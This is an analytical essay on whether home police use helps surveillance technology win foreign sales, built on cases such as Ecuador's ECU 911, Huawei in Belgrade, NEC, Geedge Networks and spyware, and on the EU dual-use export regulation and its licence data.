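ECU 911, Ecuador's emergency and surveillance network, began with a commission of security ministry and navy staff, which the government formed in 2008 to study smart city projects in Argentina, Brazil, China, England, Spain and the United States. *La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad* (Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane, 2023) gives this history, drawing on interviews with five current and former Ecuadorian officials. In Beijing, officials saw the system the city had used for that year's Olympic Games. They expressed interest, and China offered to finance something similar if the state-owned company CEIEC built it. A second commission went to Beijing in January 2011 to settle the terms. The security minister signed an agreement with CEIEC soon afterwards, and President Rafael Correa opened the first centre, near Guayaquil, in February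 2012.

The launchpad claim predicts this order of events. But the Ecuadorians had also studied projects in five other countries, so a working installation did not set China apart. According to the officials, China stood out because it offered finance.

The other countries' systems still shaped ECU 911. One former director said Ecuador copied British practice for video surveillance and American practice for emergency calls, and Britain's College of Policing later sent specialists to train the camera operators. Most of the equipment came from Chinese companies, though the American firm Hewlett Packard supplied data storage. This suggests that seeing a system at work can make a government want a similar one, even if it then buys most of the equipment from other suppliers.

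It is also unclear whether CEIEC built the system the visitors saw in Beijing. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane describe it as a company with experience of integrating projects in Africa and Asia. The Chinese government, which controlled both the finance and the company, decided which firm would profit from what the visitors saw.

AidData thinks the $240 million probably came out of a larger China Development Bank loan made in 2011, worth about $2 billion, and it applied that loan's terms to ECU 911. The interest rate and repayment schedule usually quoted for the project are therefore inferences. AidData also places the money in the discretionary part of the larger loan, which might mean that Ecuador had some freedom over how to use it. The officials, however, remember a condition that CEIEC do the work, and their account is the better guide to how the supplier was chosen because they were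 closer to the negotiations.

They also had an interest in presenting ECU 911 as their own design. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane raise a similar objection to a 2019 *New York Times* article that treated the network as an extension of China's surveillance state. In their view, its reporters relied on the government of Lenín Moreno, who had fallen out with Correa, and consulted nobody from Correa's side. Both objections are reasonable, but they concern who controlled the system and how it was used, so they give little reason to doubt the dates of the visits.

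After the sale, Ecuador depended on its supplier. CEIEC handed over the source code of the central software, but Ecuadorian technicians never changed it themselves and asked CEIEC's staff to do it instead. The company provided technical support until December 2018. Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) argues that the loan left little room to use other suppliers or to audit the system independently. A buyer this dependent is likely to return to the same company for upgrades, whatever the company does at home. China also paid for some of the later work. According to AidData, the Chinese embassy agreed in 2015 to donate goods worth $15.4 million, and another $10 million followed in 2016 for a laboratory.

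### From Ecuador to Bolivia and Venezuela

CEIEC then used ECU 911 to sell elsewhere. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane write that it offered similar projects on a smaller scale to other countries in the region and sold some of them, including in Bolivia and Venezuela. The Venezuelan system does not appear smaller, since by their figures it has about 30,000 cameras in 19 states, while Ecuador's had about 6,400 at its largest. TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019) cites the *New York Times* finding that Venezuela, Bolivia and Angola had bought replicas.

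This is the most literal kind of reference deployment, and the installation was in a third country, as it was when Innovatrics, in Chile, cited schools in Brazil. Ecuador's first centre opened only in February 2012, and Venezuela's system has been running since 2013. So Venezuelan officials could have seen a new command centre before they signed, but hardly any record of results.

*Chinese technology improves Ecuador's emergency reaction capability*, an account of CEIEC's work, says that Venezuela and Bolivia signed "as a result" of Ecuador's success, and that Peru and Argentina had expressed interest in cooperating with China. Most visits lead to interest rather than a sale. All three countries that bought replicas were partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending and construction abroad, so political ties could also explain the sales.

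### What a visit tells a buyer

A visit costs the seller little and lets the buyer watch a system run by people who know it well, but their skill makes the visit weaker evidence of the system's quality. Beijing had the cameras and trained staff that Ecuador lacked, and TechNode reports that critics later questioned ECU 911's effectiveness for that reason. The hosts also choose what their guests see. Ecuador's officials reduced this problem by looking at six countries, and a former director said the comparison taught them about weaknesses as well as strengths.

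Some trips follow a sale and so cannot explain it. For example, a small group of Ecuadorian technicians went to China to learn how ECU 911 worked, then taught their colleagues at home.

Chinese president Xi Jinping toured the Quito centre in November 2016, and staff told him how it had helped after the earthquake that April. CEIEC already had its Venezuelan contract by then, so the tour cannot explain that sale, but it gave the company a head of state's endorsement to show later customers.

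### Belgrade's trial and secret contract

Serbia's interior ministry tried Huawei's cameras on its own premises before it bought them. Huawei described the project in a case study on its website, which the Serbian digital rights group SHARE Foundation summarised before Huawei took it down. According to SHARE Foundation's *Huawei knows everything about cameras in Belgrade* (2019), Huawei wrote that the arrest of a hit-and-run driver in China had led the ministry to start the cooperation. Huawei then installed nine test cameras at five sites, including the ministry's headquarters, a sports arena and a police station. The cameras read number plates, recognised faces and analysed behaviour. After the trial, Huawei and the ministry signed a strategic partnership in 2017.

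Huawei dates the fatal crash to 2015, while RFE/RL and Hertie School give 2014. The arrest came well before the agreement whichever date is right. It is good evidence of how Huawei got the ministry's attention, but after the trial the ministry had its own results. It would probably not have signed the agreement if the nine cameras had failed, despite the Chinese arrest. If they worked as well as Huawei says, the ministry might have bought them without the arrest, provided that it had still thought to test them.

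Nobody outside the two parties knows who paid or on what terms. SHARE Foundation's *New surveillance cameras in Belgrade* reports that the ministry refused the group's request for information on the grounds that every document about the purchase was confidential. The deal could have involved a Chinese loan, as in Ecuador, or a low price, or no other bidder. University of Lodz's *What's Next for Huawei's Safe City Project in Belgrade?* (2021) notes that even the number of cameras is hard to establish. Officials announced 1,000 cameras at 800 locations, but RFE/RL puts the number purchased at about 8,000.

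Huawei's case study disappeared soon after SHARE Foundation wrote about it. It had been useful for selling to other police forces, but it also gave Serbian citizens details that their ministry was withholding. A supplier may have to give up its best advertisement when the customer wants secrecy.

The Serbian ministry bought the equipment before it tried to legalise facial recognition, in a 2021 draft law that the government withdrew after protests. The cameras' facial recognition was still switched off when RFE/RL reported on the project. If copying China's rules had opened the market for Chinese products, the law should have come before the sale. China's approval of facial recognition for its own police did not give Serbian police the right to use it.

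RFE/RL also mentions a report that the ministry was negotiating for facial recognition software from the Swedish firm Griffeye that could in theory work with Huawei's cameras. That was years before Sweden authorised its own police to use live facial recognition. Griffeye's customers already included Europol, the EU's police agency, which might well have impressed a ministry in a country that hopes to join the EU.

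### Fingerprint systems in San Francisco

NEC, the Japanese electronics company, is the clearest case of a supplier selling first to its home police and then to foreign police. In a 2015 history, NEC says it began researching automated fingerprint identification in 1971 and had its first working system, for Japan's National Police Agency, in 1982. San Francisco's police had an NEC system in 1984. Stock (1988), in *Historical Overview of Automated Fingerprint Identification Systems*, confirms that NEC developed the technology for the Japanese police. Computer fingerprint matching predates what most people now call AI, but it identifies people from images for the police, and its history is long enough to show what happened after the first foreign sale.

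San Francisco chose its supplier by competitive bidding. Ken Moses of the city's police recalled in an interview with Government Technology, a trade magazine, that the city received three bids, from NEC, the American company Rockwell and a firm that had built a similar system for Scotland Yard. NEC won, and its system went live in February 1984. When the city made its choice, NEC could have pointed to little more than a year of the system's operation in Japan.

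The Scotland Yard system also had a home customer, one of the most famous police forces in the world. If home use were enough to win a sale abroad, its maker should have had at least as good a chance as NEC. This is the only one of the seven cases in which home use came first and the foreign buyer said no. The failure is modest, because a single lost bid does not show how the system sold elsewhere, and a firm with an excellent product might lose on price.

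By the late 1980s, every major maker of automated fingerprint systems had police in its own country as customers. Moore (1988), in *Automated Fingerprint Identification Standard and Performance*, compares four groups of systems: one that the British Home Office used, the FBI's and a related commercial reader, a French one and NEC's. Since all the leading competitors had this advantage, it can't explain which of them won, but it may explain why these firms were competing and others were not. Police work paid for development and gave engineers real fingerprints to work on, and a company without either would have struggled to enter the market.

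San Francisco in turn soon became a reference for other buyers. The Los Angeles Times (1987) described a California report that cited the city's results. In the system's first year, police ran 5,514 searches on prints from crime scenes and made 1,001 identifications, about one in five. They solved 816 cases that way, including 58 homicides, compared with 52 cases the year before. Officials also credited the system with a 26% fall in burglaries, but that claim is harder to accept because burglary rates change for many reasons. The search and case figures would have been hard for a police chief in another American city to ignore, and they came from an American force, though the machine was Japanese.

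Later NEC publicity relied on foreign customers and foreign tests. NEC (2015) listed systems in more than 40 countries, naming South Africa's national identity scheme and several American police networks. It also advertised its first place in fingerprint tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company announcement about a sale to the Philippine national police cites the same ranking. The Japanese police may have been essential to NEC's first sale, but they may have been almost irrelevant by its fortieth. Even if Japan had banned the technology in 1990, NEC could still have pointed to San Francisco as an example.

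### Face recognition that foreign police used first

NEC's face recognition seems to have spread in the opposite direction, from foreign buyers to Japanese ones. *顔認証とAI の最前線* (Imaoka, 2020), a presentation by an NEC researcher, says the company first won a NIST face recognition test in 2009 and had won five by 2018. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs adopted the technology around 2010, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand renews airport facial biometrics contract with NEC and partner*. Chicago's police were using it by 2013. The uses on record in Japan are later. Japan's customs service began using it at Narita airport in April 2019 (NEC, 2019). In March 2020, police throughout Japan began matching photographs of people they had previously arrested with images from cameras and social media, according to The Japan Times (2020), which did not name the supplier.

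An NEC article in the Japanese trade journal 防犯設備 ("crime prevention equipment", 2017) presents two examples as proof of the company's face recognition. In 2013, a man stole a phone at gunpoint on a train near Chicago, and a camera in the carriage recorded his face. Police searched their database for the face, and NEC's software ranked the suspect first. Witnesses and other evidence then led to his arrest, and a court sent him to prison in 2014. The second example is an experiment on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Researchers at Michigan State University mixed photographs of the two bombers into a million police photographs from Florida and searched with an image taken at the scene. For one of the bombers, the software returned a picture from social media as the closest match.

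NEC told these stories to Japanese readers three years before Japanese police began using face matching nationwide. The foreign examples helped make the case for face matching at home, since a Japanese official who worried that the technology was untried could be told that it had already helped convict someone in Chicago.

The dates don't rule out earlier customers in Japan, such as a company that used NEC's software to control entry to a building. Home use of NEC's fingerprint systems may also have helped indirectly. NEC had been selling these systems to police forces around the world since the 1980s, and a force that trusted the company with fingerprints had a reason to try its face recognition. In that case, the 1982 contract with the Japanese police contributed to face recognition sales 30 years later, but home approval of face recognition did not.

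### Geedge Networks and the Great Firewall

Geedge Networks is a Chinese company that sells governments equipment to monitor and filter internet traffic. Its staff and code have links to the Great Firewall, China's national censorship system. In 2025, a leak exposed more than 100,000 of its internal documents. Its software also identifies and profiles individual users, so it counts as surveillance AI.

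By the reported dates, Geedge was involved in Kazakhstan and Ethiopia before its large project in Xinjiang. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, founded the company in 2018. The Diplomat's *Did Kazakhstan Import a Commercialized Version of China's Great Firewall?* (2025) reports that its relationship with Kazakhstan began around 2019. A leaked image from October 2020 lists a national centre and 17 other cities running Geedge products there. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) dates its work in Ethiopia to about 2021, the Xinjiang project to 2022, and its arrival in Pakistan and Myanmar to 2023.

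Geedge's technology is older than the company. Many of Geedge's engineers, including its chief technology officer, came from MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* reproduces MESA's official timeline, according to which the laboratory helped to secure China's networks during the Communist Party congress of 2012 and began large-scale installation of a traffic-processing platform called SAPP in 2014. SAPP is also a core component of Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, so part of what Kazakhstan bought had very probably been in use in China for years.

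Computer scientists have since linked the product directly to the Great Firewall. For *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a working copy of the gateway from the leaked code. They used its peculiarities, such as the way it generates random numbers, to recognise the same or similar equipment in China's network. Cimpanu (2026), in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, adds that only one of three known components that block sites by sending false addresses matched the Geedge code. The Great Firewall has several suppliers. The leaked code history goes back only to November 2024, so the match can't show whether China or Kazakhstan had this version first.

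Foreign customers improve the product too. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes a shared database of servers that people use to get round censorship. When one customer's equipment finds such a server, Geedge can add it to the block lists of all the others. The company also tests new features in China and sends them abroad in software updates. Because both exports and home use improve the product, a government that banned it at home would end only one source of improvement.

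Buyers hardly needed a demonstration of the Great Firewall, because it is the best-known censorship system in the world and anyone who has tried to open a blocked site in China has seen it work. Geedge's founder, Fang, is best known for that project. According to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025), the company's website claims more than 40 "global service providers" as users but names no country. Geedge's reputation seems to have come from Fang and the Great Firewall, and little of it from published customer lists.

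Kazakhstan also had its own reasons to buy from Geedge. In 2015 its state-backed telecoms company announced that every user would have to install a government certificate, which would have let the authorities read encrypted traffic. The plan stalled because installing the certificate on every device was impractical. Google, Mozilla and Apple resisted a second attempt in 2019. Geedge arrived at about that time, offering another way to get some of what the government had wanted from the certificate.

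Pakistan shows that a sale can partly replace existing surveillance and partly add to it. The Canadian company Sandvine had supplied the country's monitoring system but left in 2023 under pressure from US sanctions. Geedge took over, building on the hardware Sandvine left behind. Pakistan would have kept monitoring its internet if Sandvine had stayed, so much of Geedge's sale was a change of supplier. The rest was new capability, since Global Voices reports that the upgraded system was better at tracking local traffic and blocking tools for evading censorship. China's home use may explain that improvement, but Geedge got the opening because Sandvine left.

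According to Tong and Cai, the leak contains little information on prices and contracts, so it is unclear who paid for most of this. They also found no explicit instruction from the Chinese state to export. The state contributed earlier and less directly, through the laboratory that trained the engineers and wrote some of the code.

### Spyware and the export licence

Governments that use spyware try to hide it, so a supplier can't easily invite foreign officials to watch police in its own country use the product. The supplier can instead demonstrate it on its own phone, but it still needs its government's permission to export.

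Greece licensed exports of the Predator spyware, but its government has denied ever buying or using it, so the licences don't show that the state used the tool at home. If the denial is true, the state allowed foreign sales of a tool that had no official customer at home. Otherwise, home use may have come before the exports, but sellers could not cite it openly because the government denied it. The licences are the only part of the Greek state's role that anyone can document.

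NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the spyware Pegasus, can sell abroad only with a licence from Israel's defence ministry. When Israel shortened its list of permitted destinations in 2021, the change therefore mattered more to NSO than any purchase by the Israeli police could. A licence removes an obstacle to a sale but, unlike a reference, doesn't make anybody want the product, so its effect should show up mostly when a government refuses one.

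Spyware firms also get unsolicited publicity from reports of attacks. *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) counts at least 18 EU officials and 10 members of the European Parliament among the targets. They include the Parliament's president, who was targeted with Predator, and a former member of its own spyware inquiry, whose phone was hacked with Pegasus. An intelligence agency that reads such a list learns that these products can reach senior politicians' phones, and it can see how that would be useful without a reference from a police force.

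Kazakhstan appears to have bought from both Israeli and Chinese sellers, although the two countries have very different home markets and export rules. According to The Diplomat, Amnesty International's researchers found the Israeli spyware Pegasus on the phones of several Kazakh activists in 2021, and reporters believed that the government was behind it.

Some of this technology also spreads without any sale. Panagiotopoulos cites Google's evidence from 2024 that Russian state hackers were using methods "identical or strikingly similar" to those of NSO and Intellexa, the company that sells Predator. This happened without a licence or the help of a home customer.

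### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Did home use come first? | Did the buyer see or cite it? | Who paid? | What did the seller's government do? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECU 911, Ecuador | Yes, in Beijing in 2008 | Yes, on visits | Ecuador, with a Chinese state loan | Offered finance and chose the state-owned builder | Sale, 2011 |
| Huawei cameras, Belgrade | Yes | Yes, through an arrest by Chinese police | Secret | Its police made the arrest | Agreement, 2017 |
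| NEC fingerprints, San Francisco | Yes, from 1982 | Unclear | The city | Its police were the first customer | Sale, live in 1984 |
| Scotland Yard's fingerprint system, San Francisco | Yes | Unclear | Nobody | Its police used the system | Lost bid |
| NEC faces, New Zealand and Chicago | No, on known dates | No sign of it; NEC cited American tests | New Zealand's government; unclear in Chicago | No known part | In use by about 2010 and 2013 |
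| Geedge, Kazakhstan | Older code yes, the company's own product unclear | Probably knew of the Great Firewall | Unclear | Its laboratory trained the engineers | In use by 2020 |
| Predator, Madagascar | No, according to the Greek government | No sign of it | Unclear | Issued two export licences | Licensed, 2021 |

Home use clearly came first in four of the seven cases, including the lost bid. These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because most of them became known through a sale.

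Studying only exported products can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 500 surveillance products, home police use 400 of them, and 5% of all products reach a foreign buyer whether or not home police use them. A researcher who studied every exported product would find 25, of which 20 had a home police customer first. Home use would seem to have led to exports in 80% of cases, although in this example it made no difference. To do better, the researcher would also need to count the 380 products that home police used but no foreign buyer bought.

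A single case is enough for narrower conclusions. NEC's face recognition reached foreign governments before any known use by the Japanese state, so home use is not necessary for export. The Scotland Yard system shows that home use is not sufficient either. Ecuador and Belgrade show that officials sometimes act on what they have seen or heard of another country's police. There is no evidence in either case that the firm that won the contract had built what impressed them.

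The best evidence in these histories concerns the sellers who lost, but there is little of it. Ecuador looked at projects in six countries before it bought mainly from one, and San Francisco had three bidders. In both places, a losing seller also had a working system at home. Officials in Ecuador recalled that a loan set the winner apart from the rest.

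## The EU dual-use regulation and its licence data

A firm may need its own government's permission to export surveillance technology to a foreign police force. EU governments grant or refuse that permission under *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), known as the dual-use regulation because it covers products, software and technology with both civil and military uses. One of its aims is to keep surveillance technology away from governments that would use it for repression. It bears on the launchpad claim because officials might be more willing to license a product that their own police use, and because foreign buyers might take the licence as a recommendation.

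### Listed products and the catch-all

Annex I of the regulation lists more than 1,800 items, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It follows the lists that governments agree on in groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members. An exporter needs a licence to send any listed item out of the EU, even to a customer who would use it lawfully. Emailing software or letting a foreign customer download it counts as exporting, so the rules also cover sales that don't appear in customs data.

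The list covers six kinds of surveillance product, but not facial recognition. The six are equipment that intercepts phone and data traffic, systems that index the internet traffic of a whole network, tools for planting and controlling spyware, software police use to analyse intercepted communications, code-breaking tools, and forensic tools that extract data from locked devices.

Article 5 contains a catch-all control for products outside the list, a rule that can require a licence because of a product's likely use. It applies only to cyber-surveillance items, which Article 2(20) defines as dual-use items "specially designed" for the "covert surveillance" of people by gathering or analysing data from computer and telecoms systems. An exporter needs a licence for such an item if the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights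 or humanitarian law. An exporter who knows that the buyer intends such a use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. An exporter who only suspects it needs a licence in some countries but not in others, because the regulation leaves that to national law.

In May 2026, ten member states (Belgium only in part) required a licence on suspicion for unlisted surveillance products, according to the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026). They include Denmark, Italy and Sweden, but not Germany, France, Spain, Greece or the Netherlands. Herta, in Barcelona, therefore has a lighter duty than a competitor in Milan would. Six other countries, including Austria and Finland, require a licence on suspicion for unlisted products that might help to make weapons of mass destruction, but have no equivalent rule for surveillance.

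National authorities, not the Commission, decide each licence application. Experts from the Commission and the member states judge together, case by case, whether an unlisted product meets the definition. A state that requires a licence under the catch-all normally tells the other states, which have 30 working days to review the information. The Commission can publish an EU-wide notice about a product only if every member state agrees that the product needs a licence.

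A member state that wants to go further can write its own control list for reasons of public security or human rights. Spain could therefore require licences for facial recognition exports without waiting for the rest of the EU. Member states can also require licences for items on another state's list. The Commission published an updated compilation of the national lists in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

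Officials deciding a licence application must take account of human rights, and for cyber-surveillance items they should consider the risk of repression in particular. The campaign group Human Rights Watch thinks this is too weak, pointing out in *Looking the Other Way* (2026) that a duty to consider a buyer's record doesn't oblige officials to refuse a licence.

### A facial recognition exporter and the 2024 guidelines

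In October 2024 EU governments approved the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which advise companies on the catch-all. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that the guidelines mainly clarify when a company should alert the licensing authority. They set out four steps, illustrated here with an invented Spanish company. Its software compares faces on live cameras with a police watchlist, and a railway police force outside the EU wants it for its stations.

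The company begins by classifying the product. The software isn't in Annex I, so the company has to check whether it meets the definition of a cyber-surveillance item. The phrase most likely to exclude it is "specially designed". According to the guidelines, an item is designed for covert surveillance if its technical features suit that purpose and objectively make it possible. The same paragraph adds a stricter condition, that covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the product's development. The station software easily meets the first condition, since passengers can't tell that a camera is comparing their faces with a list. The company can argue that it doesn't meet the second, because the same matching engine opens office doors and checks passports. The guidelines recognise that facial recognition has such uses and doesn't automatically fall within the definition.

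A company that sells to banks, airports and police at home can credibly say that it did not develop its engine mainly for covert surveillance, while one whose only customer is an intelligence service can't. Home sales could therefore help a firm export by keeping its product outside the licensing system, which is a separate advantage from data, money or reputation. This advantage comes from the civilian customers, so police contracts would not add to it.

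A system can also fall outside the regulation's definition if its surveillance is not covert. Surveillance is covert if the people being watched are unaware of it and so have no chance to leave or change their behaviour. A large sign at the station entrance might therefore be enough to make the system overt. Under the guidelines, however, surveillance in a public place may still be covert if the operator uses the data for purposes that people don't know about. A sign that mentions theft would not cover a search for opposition activists. The company also has to classify its product before the sale, but the railway normally puts up the signs afterwards.

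The word "covert" also fits poorly with how some governments use cameras. Police who want to deter protest may prefer people to know that the cameras recognise faces. The more openly police use this feature, the harder it is to call the system covert, even though the effect on protesters may be worse.

The definition also requires data from computer or telecoms systems, so it excludes ordinary video cameras. Human Rights Watch includes video surveillance among the unlisted products that the catch-all might cover, but the guidelines mention it in that context only to exclude it. Software that analyses stored images and complete systems that join cameras to AI can both qualify. The guidelines are less clear about software that matches live images without storing them.

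| Product | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that intercepts mobile phone traffic | Always needs a licence | Listed in Annex I |
| Face matching built for an intelligence service to search stored footage | Catch-all can apply | Covert surveillance was the main purpose of the design |
| Face matching for stations, from an engine with many civilian uses | Uncertain, and probably outside | "Specially designed" is doubtful, and signs may make it overt |
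| Face matching for school roll call | Outside | Pupils know about it, and it checks identity |
| Cameras without recognition software | Outside | They take no data from computer or telecoms systems |

The entries are readings of the guidelines, and a national authority could decide otherwise.

If the company concludes that its software is a cyber-surveillance item, it then assesses how a buyer could misuse it. The guidelines list red flags, such as marketing that mentions covert surveillance and evidence that someone has misused a similar product for repression. A company can avoid the marketing flag by advertising "public safety", but it can do less about reports of misuse. Reports about Indian, Serbian or Chinese installations could count against any supplier of similar software.

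In the third step, the company should read the buyer's statement of intended use, learn about human rights in the destination country and consider whether someone might pass the product on. One red flag is an end user with clear ties to a government known for repression, such as a state railway police force under that government. In the last step, the company uses its findings to prevent harm. It should stop activities that contribute to abuses, and it may share its findings with the authorities.

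An exporter may see several red flags and still not have to apply for a licence. The legal duty to report begins when the exporter is aware that the buyer intends repression, and awareness means positive knowledge, not just knowing that misuse is possible. Our Spanish company could know that the country's police have a poor record without knowing what the railway police plan. In Italy or Sweden, the same facts might give it grounds for suspicion, and it would then need a licence.

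This gives a company an incentive not to investigate too closely. The guidelines are meant to prevent that by requiring exporters to take steps to inform themselves. Human Rights Watch cites a leaflet in which Germany's export office warns that deliberately looking away may amount to awareness. But the authority can't act until it learns of the sale, and a company that has classified its product as exempt has no reason to report it.

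### Home use in the four steps

None of the four steps requires the company to check whether police in its own country are allowed to use the software, or whether they do. The closest is a red flag for evidence that someone has used the product unlawfully against an EU country or for unlawful surveillance of an EU citizen, so home law matters there only after someone has broken it.

Oddly, this can leave a company whose product is banned with fewer red flags than one whose product was used unlawfully. If an Italian court ruled that a city's police had unlawfully run the software on residents, the company would have to treat the ruling as a red flag when it next sold abroad. But there would be no unlawful use on record, and so no red flag, if a ban had kept every European police force from using the software.

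Officials could still take home law into account. The regulation requires them to weigh all relevant considerations, and a ministry might reasonably ask why foreign railway passengers should have less protection than its own citizens. It might also be less concerned about a tool that its own police use every day. There is no public evidence that ministries do either, because they rarely publish reasons for individual decisions. Officials won't consider these questions at all if the product falls outside the definition and the company never applies for a licence.

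Home approval therefore has no formal role in the EU's licensing of surveillance exports. A parliament's decision to authorise or ban police facial recognition does not make an export licence easier or harder to get. If home approval does increase exports, as the launchpad claim holds, it must do so through the market.

### Licences granted and refused

The European Commission reports that member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, for 71 destinations. They granted 293 licences and refused 13.

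| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Refusals | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

The refusal rate fell only slightly, and with so few refusals, the change could easily be due to chance. The two years may also not cover the same countries, since Human Rights Watch notes that only 14 member states supplied data for 2023. The decisions in 2024 total 306, 14 fewer than the applications. Some companies may have withdrawn their applications, and some cases probably ran into the following year.

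Officials seem somewhat stricter about surveillance than about other dual-use goods. They refused 487 exports of other items in 2024 and issued 18,549 individual licences, a refusal rate of about 2.6%. The comparison is rough because some of the refusals may have concerned broader kinds of licence.

The 4% refusal rate can understate the share of sales the rules stop, because it leaves out sales that companies drop when they expect a refusal. If companies had dropped another 80 sales in 2024 for that reason, the rules would have stopped 93 of 400 sales, or 23%, and the published rate would still be 4%. The rate can also overstate the rules' effect, because a refused buyer may find another supplier. EU governments reduce this risk among themselves by sharing their refusals and consulting each other before licensing an essentially identical deal, but they can't do the same with suppliers in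 China or Israel.

The figures provide little information about surveillance AI. Of the 320 applications, 233 (73%) were for telecoms interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. Mulassano (2026), in *Dual-use goods*, reports none for forensic tools. Communication monitoring software is the closest category to surveillance AI, because police use it to search intercepted messages, map a suspect's contacts and track the suspect's movements.

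That leaves 23 applications for everything else, including internet surveillance systems, code-breaking tools and unlisted products. Even if all 23 had been for facial recognition, they would have made up only 7% of the total, and the true share is likely to be far lower. Yet European firms do export facial recognition. Herta's software runs in Indian railway stations, and Innovatrics supplies schools in Brazil. Little of this trade appears in the data, probably because most of it needs no licence.

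### What member states disclose

The regulation requires the Commission to publish an annual report that covers applications by item, the member state concerned, the destinations and the decisions. Under the Commission's January 2024 reporting guidelines, member states fill in four separate spreadsheets, which give applications by type of product, applications by destination, total licences and total refusals. A reader of the reports can therefore learn that someone applied to export spyware and that someone applied to export to a particular country, but not whether the spyware was for that country or whether officials approved the export.

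Between late 2024 and early 2026, Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests for the missing data to all 27 member states. Seven states sent the data they had given to the Commission. Authorities in six countries and two Belgian regions replied that they had nothing to report. Another 12 requests failed, including those to Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which host some of the largest exporters. France did not respond. The Dutch government refused to release data that it was already publishing in some form on a ministry website.

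The researchers could match products to buyers only where the spreadsheets allowed it. Poland's applications for 2023 were all for interception systems, and Poland had refused none. Rwanda was among the destinations, so at least one application must have been to export interception systems there. Bulgaria supplied figures for licences instead of applications, which showed that it had approved exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022.

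Both destinations have a record of spying on critics. Rwandan authorities have used the Pegasus spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017, and security researchers have linked Azerbaijan to Pegasus attacks on journalists and activists in Armenia. Poland's ministry told Human Rights Watch that several agencies had assessed the Rwandan case and that "no such risk was identified". Bulgaria's minister said the country allows no exports that conflict with its human rights commitments, but declined to discuss Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy.

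Human Rights Watch describes these as exports, but a licence doesn't prove delivery. The Polish ministry did confirm that it issued the licence. The most serious omission for the launchpad claim is that the spreadsheets don't name companies, so nobody can use them to check whether police in Poland or Bulgaria had bought the same equipment first.

The words "specially designed" in the definition keep some products out of the statistics. The Swedish company MSAB, for example, makes tools that get past a phone's passcode and copy its contents, and trade records show sales to India every year from 2023. When Human Rights Watch asked why such exports were missing from the reports, the Swedish licensing authority pointed to the guidelines, under which forensic tools that are not specially designed for covert surveillance fall outside the definition. The owner of a seized phone generally knows that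 the police have it. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that MSAB's tools had been abused in India. Sweden also withholds some figures from the Commission on grounds of secrecy, so the EU totals are incomplete even for products that meet the definition.

The Commission answered that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions on dual-use exports", according to Human Rights Watch's *European Union surveillance technology sold to rights violators* (2026). It also said that so few companies exported these products that more detailed figures could identify them. The regulation's preamble lends this some support, since it mentions commercial confidentiality and the danger that suppliers outside the EU will make sales that member states have refused to license.

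Confidentiality is a legitimate concern in a small country with one exporter of interception systems, where a table of products and destinations would amount to a customer list. The concern is much weaker for Germany or Italy. The worry about undercutting applies mainly to recent refusals, so publishing the data after two or three years would remove most of it. Human Rights Watch is also right that the regulation's wording seems to call for the connected figures. Seven governments released their spreadsheets, so it is hard to argue that disclosure is out of the question.

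Of the companies in the report, MSAB, the spyware maker NSO Group and NSO's Bulgarian affiliate, Circles, did not answer Human Rights Watch's questions. The clearest statement of an exporter's case comes from a dispute about aeroplanes.

### How broadly "dual-use" reads

An Austrian manufacturer wanted to send training aircraft, a flight simulator, parts and technology to Myanmar, where military pilots would use them for basic training. The Austrian authorities allowed the export in 2019, and the company delivered some of the order. In 2023 the authorities blocked a further export, arguing that the aircraft could be used to train military pilots and fly reconnaissance missions, and so contribute to human rights violations. The company challenged the decision in court.

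The law firm CMS summarises the arguments of both sides. The manufacturer says that its aircraft are civilian because they were not designed for military use and basic training is the same for soldiers and civilians. The authorities reply that the legal test is whether an item can be used for military purposes, and note that soldiers could fly over an area and look out of the window. The company objects that this reasoning would make any product dual-use, since an army can find some use for almost anything.

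Austria's Federal Administrative Court leaned towards the authorities and in August 2025 asked the EU's Court of Justice how to read the definition. In September 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, one of the EU court's advocates general, recommended a broad reading that takes account of security and human rights. Euractiv's *Un avis de la CJUE soutient une définition plus large des biens* (2026) reports that, in her view, governments would still have to meet specific conditions for each trade restriction, such as a risk that the export will contribute to abuses. The judges need not follow her advice.

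The case matters for surveillance AI because a cyber-surveillance item must be a dual-use item before the rest of the definition applies. On the broad reading, a supplier of school roll call software could not successfully argue that its product has no military use, because an army could use the same software to check who enters a base. The supplier could still rely on the words "covert" and "specially designed" in the definition, which the case does not concern. A broad ruling alone would therefore bring few facial recognition products under licence. It would matter more for national control lists, where a government can name a product without showing that it is covert.

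### The evaluation of the regulation

On 23 July 2026, the European Commission opened a public consultation on the whole regulation, with a deadline of 15 October. Its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* explains that the regulation requires this evaluation, including a review of Article 5, and that the findings will go to the European Parliament, the member states and an advisory committee. There are separate surveys for businesses and researchers.

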